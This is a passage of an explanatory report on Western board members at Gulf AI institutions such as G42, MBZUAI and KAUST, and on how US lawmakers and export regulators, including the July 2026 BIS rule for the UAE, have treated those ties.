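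AMD requires its directors to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest and to promptly disclose any conflict to the chair and the lead independent director. Su is the chair, so she would disclose hers to the lead independent director, Nora Denzel. AMD's audit committee must also approve transactions above $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. The company reported none for 2025, but it could still have sold chips to MBZUAI that year, because a seat on a customer's board does not normally count as a material interest by itself.

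AMD was more explicit in a similar case. When Denzel joined Sony's board, AMD's directors decided that she would leave any discussion involving Sony. The same passage of the proxy statement does not mention MBZUAI, partly because it covers which directors count as independent, and Su, as chief executive, is not independent. Removing her from every discussion of Gulf sales would also be impractical, since approving such sales is part of her job. MBZUAI could more easily exclude her from its own decisions about computing and say publicly that it has done so.

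Neither AMD nor the university appears to have commented on the matter, and Su's reasons for accepting the post are not on record. The university's announcement quoted only Sheikh Tahnoon, and AMD mentions the trusteeship in one line of Su's biography.

### M42's advisory board

M42, a health company in Abu Dhabi, came out of a merger between G42's healthcare business and Mubadala's in 2022. It has more than 20,000 employees and runs hospitals including Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi. Mid-East.Info's *M42 unveils Advisory Board of world-renowned health and technology experts* names four advisers, and all of them have their main posts in the West:

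- David Rhew, global chief medical officer of Microsoft
- David Sinclair, a professor of genetics at Harvard Medical School
- Chris Evans, chief executive of the drug company Ellipses Pharma
- James Mault, chief executive of BioIntelliSense, which makes devices for monitoring patients

M42 said the four advisers would offer strategic direction and insights into new technology, encourage "connections", and help it build partnerships and expand into new markets. It did not disclose their pay, how long they would serve or how often they would meet. The announcement quoted M42's chief executive on the value of collaboration but did not quote any of the advisers.

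Three of the four advisers work for companies that could sell to a hospital group. Rhew's appointment also gives Microsoft a second, purely advisory link to businesses that G42 helped to create. This mixture of roles is less troubling for an adviser than for a trustee, because M42 can discount advice that sounds like a sales pitch. Patients and outside researchers do not know what the advisers recommended, so they cannot discount it.

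MBZUAI's advisory board had no Westerners. The older leadership page listed its four members, all UAE officials, who met once a year to act as ambassadors for the university and make recommendations.

### KAUST and Humain

The King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, does research in AI and many other fields. KAUST's *Board of Trustees* listed 16 members in November 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is chairman, and nine more are ministers, royal advisers or other senior officials. The heads of the state oil company Aramco and of another Saudi university also have seats, and so does KAUST's president, Edward Byrne, who is a full-time employee.

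The remaining three Western outsiders all come from business. Andrew Liveris formerly ran Dow Chemical, and KAUST describes him as chairman of the electric-car maker Lucid Motors. John Thornton chairs the mining company Barrick Gold and directs a leadership programme at Tsinghua. Henry Fernandez heads the financial index company MSCI and is a trustee of Stanford. Liveris is formally the least independent of the three, because California-based Lucid belongs mostly to the Public Investment Fund, which the crown prince also chairs.

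KAUST has no working professor from a Western university on its board, whereas MBZUAI has Rus. KAUST's two emeritus trustees, Frank Rhodes and Charles Vest, were former presidents of Cornell and MIT, and both have died. The board meets at least three times a year, and the university's charter says its members owe it "wise and responsible governance and supervision". The outsiders have three of the 16 votes, so they could not stop a plan that the crown prince wanted.

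Less is public about Humain's directors. Saudi Gazette's *Crown Prince launches HUMAIN, new PIF-owned AI company to drive global innovation* (2025) names only the crown prince, as chairman. It is unclear whether any Western outsider now has a vote on the board. A stock market listing would settle this, because American investors would expect to know who the directors are. Hancock's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026) reports that Humain's chief executive wants to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029.

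### The Neom advisers and the Khashoggi killing

In October 2018 Neom, the Saudi crown prince's project to build a futuristic city on the Red Sea, announced an advisory board of well-known foreigners. Its members included Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator and had co-founded OpenAI, the former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz, the architect Norman Foster and the former European commissioner Neelie Kroes. The announcement came days after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul.

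As evidence of the killing mounted, Altman suspended his involvement until the facts were known, and Moniz, Foster and Kroes also suspended theirs. Apple said Neom had listed Jony Ive, Apple's chief designer, by mistake. A spokesman for Dan Doctoroff, head of the urban technology company Sidewalk Labs, said much the same about Doctoroff.

The mistaken listings suggest that Neom rushed to publish famous names without firmly agreeing on a role with each person. The suspensions embarrassed the project but had no legal effect on it, and the advisers lost little by them. Smith would find it harder to leave G42 over a comparable scandal, because Microsoft would still own its G42 shares and run its data centres in the UAE.

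### Qatar

Qatar has no equally well-documented case. The bodies most likely to have one are Qai, the national AI company, and the Qatar Computing Research Institute, which belongs to Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU) in Doha. It is unclear whether Qai, the institute or the university has a Western outsider on its board.

HBKU's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025), which its trustees approved in December 2025, sets standards for identifying, declaring, reviewing and managing conflicts. At MBZUAI, the president approved the equivalent policy. Approval by trustees gives a policy more authority over senior people, but does not by itself make the policy binding on the trustees.

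### Votes, reputation and academic freedom

Of the three countries, only the UAE has clearly given Western outsiders votes in a state-linked AI company, and those outsiders are investors. Outsiders hold roughly a fifth of the votes on both university boards, with two of nine at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi and three of 16 at KAUST in Saudi Arabia. Each board's chairman is a senior state figure who also controls money that the outsiders' companies might want. The non-voting appointments, at M42 and Neom, came with the longest descriptions of how well known the members were.

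The Gulf institutions reasonably defend such appointments by saying that they are young and need experience from elsewhere. In 2019 hardly anyone in Abu Dhabi had run an AI research university, and Brady, Jain and Rus could say what a good doctoral programme required. MBZUAI also gave full scholarships to all its first students, and by 2023 its students came from 44 countries, so a trustee could fairly see helping it as a public service.

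Critics of Western academics' work in the Gulf say that these academics' names make an institution look freer than its host state allows. In 2015 the UAE barred Andrew Ross, a New York University professor who had criticised the treatment of migrant workers, from entering the country, although his university has a campus in Abu Dhabi. In 2018 a UAE court sentenced Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student researching the country's security policy, to life in prison for spying. He denied the charge, and the UAE pardoned him within days, less than a year before MBZUAI announced its first board.

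Neither case involved MBZUAI or computer science, and a researcher working on machine translation may never face the limits that Ross and Hedges did. But some of the university's work is closer to politics. MBZUAI's 2023 fact book lists "security and surveillance" among the important applications of computer vision, one of the university's three original subjects. A student who wanted to research how the police use face recognition in Abu Dhabi would be studying the government that funds the university. Trustees approve its research policy, so Rus and Su could ask whether such a project would be allowed, but there is no public record of whether any trustee has.

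## What US lawmakers and regulators have made of these ties

US lawmakers and regulators have focused far more on G42 than on the Gulf's universities. Lawmakers and other critics fear that American technology will reach China through the UAE, that it will strengthen the UAE's own surveillance and armed forces, and that Emirati money is buying favourable decisions in Washington. Critics often treat these objections as one, although the evidence and the replies differ for each.

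### The China committee's letters

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, made the most detailed case about links to China. On 3 January 2024, three months before the Microsoft deal, its Republican chairman, Mike Gallagher, wrote to Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, alleging that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. He asked her to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms generally need a licence to supply. He also asked for a detailed explanation by 2 February if she decided against it.

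Gallagher cited documents the committee had reviewed to link Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies making technology with both civilian and military uses. He also objected to G42's dealings with Huawei and with BGI, a Chinese genetics company with some subsidiaries already on the Entity List. Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI did business with G42, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), a summary published six days later. Gallagher feared that G42 would pass American hardware and software to its Chinese affiliates.

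Gallagher was also suspicious of MBZUAI. Xiao held a leadership position there alongside its president, Eric Xing, and in June 2023 G42 had signed a research agreement with Petuum, an American company founded by Xing and backed by the Chinese firm Tencent. Gallagher wanted BIS to investigate whether such links were helping "illicit technology transfer". He gave no example of a transfer through the university, and shared appointments and investors are weak evidence of one. The committee's summary also went further than his letter by accusing a former UCLA scientist of stealing military-funded research. Gallagher had written only that the man did defence-funded work while taking part in a Chinese talent programme.

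In its *Statement on the New York Times article*, G42 "categorically" denied the allegations. It called its Chinese partnerships standard practice for a global technology company, and said its strategy since 2022 had been to align with American partners and not engage with Chinese ones. That date is hard to reconcile with the Huawei equipment and shares in Chinese companies it still had well into 2023.

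Gallagher nevertheless welcomed the share sales, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). In Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024), Xiao said G42 no longer needed a physical presence in China. The Commerce Department does not appear to have published a reply to Gallagher. It later approved G42 to buy advanced chips, the opposite of what he had asked it to consider.

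Gallagher's successor, John Moolenaar, took up the Microsoft deal. On 10 July 2024 he and Michael McCaul, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. They accepted that Microsoft would restrict what G42 received at first, but wanted "significantly more robust" protections before any export of sensitive technology in the deal's second phase. They asked for two things:

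- an official intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party, army and state, which the committees would see before any technology, services or research went to G42
- briefings on the intelligence and the safeguards before the government approved the second phase.

The chairmen noted that the UAE's president had recently discussed AI cooperation in Beijing. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Microsoft/G42 AI Partnership EXPLAINED* (2024) says the deal could open a "backdoor" to China's surveillance state and military research. Neither document mentions Smith's seat on G42's board, so the chairmen probably did not consider it much of a safeguard. They did describe their conversations with Microsoft as productive. No reply from Sullivan appears to be public.

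Committee staff then tried to meet G42, which had an American executive on its board, during a visit to the UAE on 16–19 July. The Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, stopped them from meeting the company and government officials, according to The Media Line's *UAE Ambassador Obstructs Meetings Between Emirati AI Firm and US Congressional Staffers*. The account comes from an unnamed congressional spokesperson, who told Reuters that the refusal had left the committee with "even more concerns".

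Democrats shared some of the worry. In January 2025 Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, urged Raimondo to include strict limits on dealings with Chinese-linked companies in the Biden administration's new AI export rules (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines*, 2025). The Trump administration rescinded those rules four months later.

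Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* cites a source who said organised smugglers had moved AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE. That is evidence about the country, not about G42. *American National Security FOR SALE*, a staff report by the Senate Banking Democrats, makes a more direct allegation. Citing the Financial Times, it says US intelligence officials reportedly caught G42 providing American technology that helped improve Chinese missiles. The Financial Times headline refers to it as UAE technology. If true, the allegation is far more serious than an old shareholding, but the intelligence behind it is not public.

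### Surveillance and Emirati power

Gallagher also objected to G42's ties to DarkMatter, an Emirati company that he called a corporate affiliate of G42. He wrote that DarkMatter developed spyware that could be used against dissidents, journalists, politicians and American companies. Xiao had held senior posts at DarkMatter's subsidiary Pegasus, which is unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name. According to the Washington Institute, a think tank, Xiao arranged a deal shortly before G42's founding between Pegasus and Huawei, which promoted the messaging app ToTok. The Senate Democrats' report quotes a New York Times account that an app Xiao once ran had been identified by American intelligence agencies as an Emirati spying tool.

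G42 denied all the letter's claims and said it worked "within strict compliance and ethical boundaries". Its agreement with Microsoft also bans the use of Microsoft's technology for surveillance. But even a complete break with China would not answer this objection, which concerns what the UAE itself might do. The Senate Democrats make a similar complaint about a $1.4 billion arms sale in May 2025, which the State Department expedited despite reports that the UAE was arming a paramilitary force in Sudan's civil war.

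Since July 2026 the Trump administration has allowed UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, to receive advanced chips without a licence. They can also obtain some military items and some goods that the US restricts for crime-control reasons. This makes Microsoft's ban on surveillance less useful, because a ministry that wanted computing power to monitor people could now buy its own chips without going through G42 or Microsoft.

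### G42's first chip authorisation

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, according to Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026). G42's allowance was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it had sought, and enough to fill a data centre of roughly 100 megawatts, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the authorisation. Only a first batch, of undisclosed size, had reached G42 by July 2026.

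In February 2026 G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" a stronger system for protecting American chips in its data centres, The National (2026) reported. The Senate Democrats objected that this let G42 help write the standards by which others would judge it. A buyer can reasonably draft its own security plan, but the licensing authority still needs to set conditions and check that the buyer meets them.

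### The July 2026 export rule

BIS then removed the licence requirement for G42, at least for a time. Its rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on 10 July 2026 and moved the UAE into a group of countries that get easier access to many sensitive American goods. For advanced chips, however, BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE as a whole and exempted a list of approved recipients.

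| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Wider exception for military and other sensitive goods | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | No licence needed | Yes | None stated |
| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027, absent further notice |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | None stated |
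| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies | Licence needed unless BIS approves them | Only if BIS approves them | Not applicable |

G42 and Core42 do not qualify for the wider exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, and MGX is not an approved recipient of any kind, as Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* points out. The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies, contractors or grantees. BIS did not name MBZUAI, and it is unclear whether a university the emirate created by statute counts as an agency.

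Microsoft's approval has no expiry date and does not depend on G42's status or on Smith's board seat. Microsoft no longer needs chip licences, so the US government can no longer use them to impose conditions. BIS can still remove a company from the list, and its separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply. BIS made the rule without inviting public comment, as export law allows, and could presumably reverse it just as quickly.

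BIS upgraded the UAE's export control status because of the country's standing as a Major Defense Partner, its support for American security interests and its promises to protect sensitive technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS also cited the UAE's help during the Iran war and its investment in the United States, which the agency valued at over $1 trillion. It did not cite Western directors or Microsoft's agreement with G42.

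### What it means to "become U.S. companies"

In its explanation of the rule, BIS says that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply to keep their approval. BIS does not define the phrase. G42 could register a parent company in Delaware, move its headquarters or sell most of its shares to Americans, and each would give the US government a very different degree of control. The phrase does not appear in the binding text. Under that text, the approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice, so G42 might need BIS to act even if it had become a US company.

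If the companies have to apply, the commerce secretary will decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives no role to the Defense Department, which normally helps review export licences.

The rule does not mention board membership either. When BIS issued it, Durban had been on G42's board for about five years and Smith for about two. If BIS had considered an American director enough assurance, it would have had little reason to impose a deadline or to ask G42 to change its nationality. The eight companies with open-ended approval are all headquartered in the United States, where regulators can inspect their records and courts can enforce orders against them. Those courts also have jurisdiction over Smith, but his seat on the board does not extend it to G42.

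Five days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. Emirati officials have reportedly promised a company "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security. No such sale appears to have been announced by early December 2026, four months before the deadline.

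A sale to American investors might change the board more than any individual appointment has. If they held most of the votes, they could normally choose most of the directors and replace the chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon. But he could keep control of a mostly American-owned company if G42 sold them shares with limited voting rights or spread the shares among many small investors. BIS has not said whether it would accept such an arrangement.

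### Just Security against Core42 and BIS

Just Security, a law and policy journal, published one of the sharper critiques of the rule. It argues that the earlier licences limited Chinese customers' remote access to Emirati data centres, and that those limits disappear when G42 no longer needs a licence. The US government would also have less legal power to require protection for model weights. The journal contends that the UAE made no new security commitments in return, and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia.

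The article overstates how many companies benefit from the rule, since it refers to state-backed companies "like G42" when only G42 and Core42 have approval. It also omits the April 2027 expiry date. But its point about remote access is strong, because a licence can require its holder to vet customers and report on them, whereas BIS published no such conditions for the approved companies. Microsoft's contract with G42 bars Chinese firms from training models with Microsoft's technology, but would not obviously cover chips that G42 buys for itself from Nvidia.

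Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, maintains that the change will strengthen AI security and has called some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He has also emphasised the need for a "verified and viable trusted control regime", with export controls and physical and digital security (U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*). The UAE's commercial attaché was blunter about China, saying "We are not hedging" (U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, *U.A.E. Commercial Attaché Discusses A:5 Designation, Pax Silica, and Expanding U.S.-U.A.E. Investment*). Ambassador Al Otaiba, who had reportedly blocked the committee's meetings, called his country one of the "most steadfast US allies" (Al Otaiba, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*).

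BIS's more concrete defence is that it keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to stop smugglers from diverting American goods. That helps with crates of chips leaving a port, but an officer cannot easily see who is renting a server over the internet. Al Kaissi's verified regime would meet the objection if an outside body did the verification and published some of its findings.

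### MGX and World Liberty Financial

The promise to favour MGX takes up one sentence of the rule, and BIS gave no separate reason for it. The promise drew attention because of MGX's dealings with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Donald Trump and his sons launched in September 2024. The company's other founders were Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons.

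Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company associated with Tahnoon secretly agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty, according to the Senate Banking Democrats, who rely largely on press reports. The Trump family's companies reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman then joined World Liberty's board. Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became its chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42.

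Two of G42's seven directors at the end of 2025 had therefore also taken board seats at a company partly owned by the president's family. The report does not accuse Smith or Durban of any part in this. Tahnoon's side made the investment through a separate company, so G42's board may never have discussed it.

In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Each USD1 token is meant to be worth exactly one dollar, and the issuer holds dollars in reserve and can keep the interest on them. At a yield of 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million, according to a Bloomberg estimate that the Democrats quote. They describe MGX as Tahnoon's own company, although it is state-backed.

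Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, attacked the rule on the day it took effect. She said Trump had made $263 million in connection with the World Liberty deal, and that his Commerce Department was now giving G42 chips without a licence (Warren, 2026, *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*). She also called on Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). On 5 August she wrote to him asking for information, citing the Emirati seats on World Liberty's board and reported warnings from Commerce Department staff (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

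The staff report lists ten decisions that it says benefited the UAE, including the chip authorisation and the approval of G42's investment in Cerebras. It says these decisions "raise the possibility" of a scheme in which the UAE paid for favours. Its evidence is mainly the size, secrecy and timing of the payments, and it cites no document or witness linking them to a particular decision. Some of the ten decisions have other plausible explanations. For example, Humain received the same chip allowance as G42 on the same day, though the report does not suggest that Saudi Arabia had bought into World Liberty.

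The July rule is harder to explain that way, because it favoured the UAE over Saudi Arabia. The war with Iran is another possible explanation. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, noted the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. But the war does not explain why BIS singled out an investment fund for favourable treatment. Even if no one traded chips for money, a president whose family has received such sums from Tahnoon's side cannot be a credible neutral judge of Tahnoon's companies.

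### What US law asks of an American director

No general US law bars an American from joining the board of G42 or MBZUAI. Export law applies to everyone, but only when they deal with controlled technology or engage in certain forbidden activities. Sending controlled technology to Abu Dhabi may require a licence, and so may releasing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States (a "deemed export"). A director can discuss budgets and published research, but could break the law by showing the board a controlled chip design. G42's approval to receive chips does not give its directors a general right to share other controlled technology.

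US law also bars Americans from supporting certain weapons programmes abroad, even if they supply no American goods. BIS relaxed part of the missile-related restriction for the UAE in July 2026. Such laws can apply to individuals, and Gallagher noted that the State Department had fined former American employees of DarkMatter under a separate law on arms exports.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act covers people who try to influence US policy or public opinion at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, company or other foreign principal. Holding a board seat in Abu Dhabi does not by itself trigger the act, which exempts some commercial, legal and academic work. Smith's campaign for easier chip exports could require him to register only if he acted for G42 or the UAE.

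Scientists who apply for federal research grants generally have to disclose outside appointments to the funding agency, including unpaid foreign ones. Daniela Rus of MIT would have to list her MBZUAI trusteeship when applying. Smith and Lisa Su would have to disclose their seats under these rules only if they applied for research grants. A 2022 law also bars grant recipients from "malign" foreign talent programmes, but it is aimed mainly at China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so it probably does not cover an ordinary trusteeship in the UAE.
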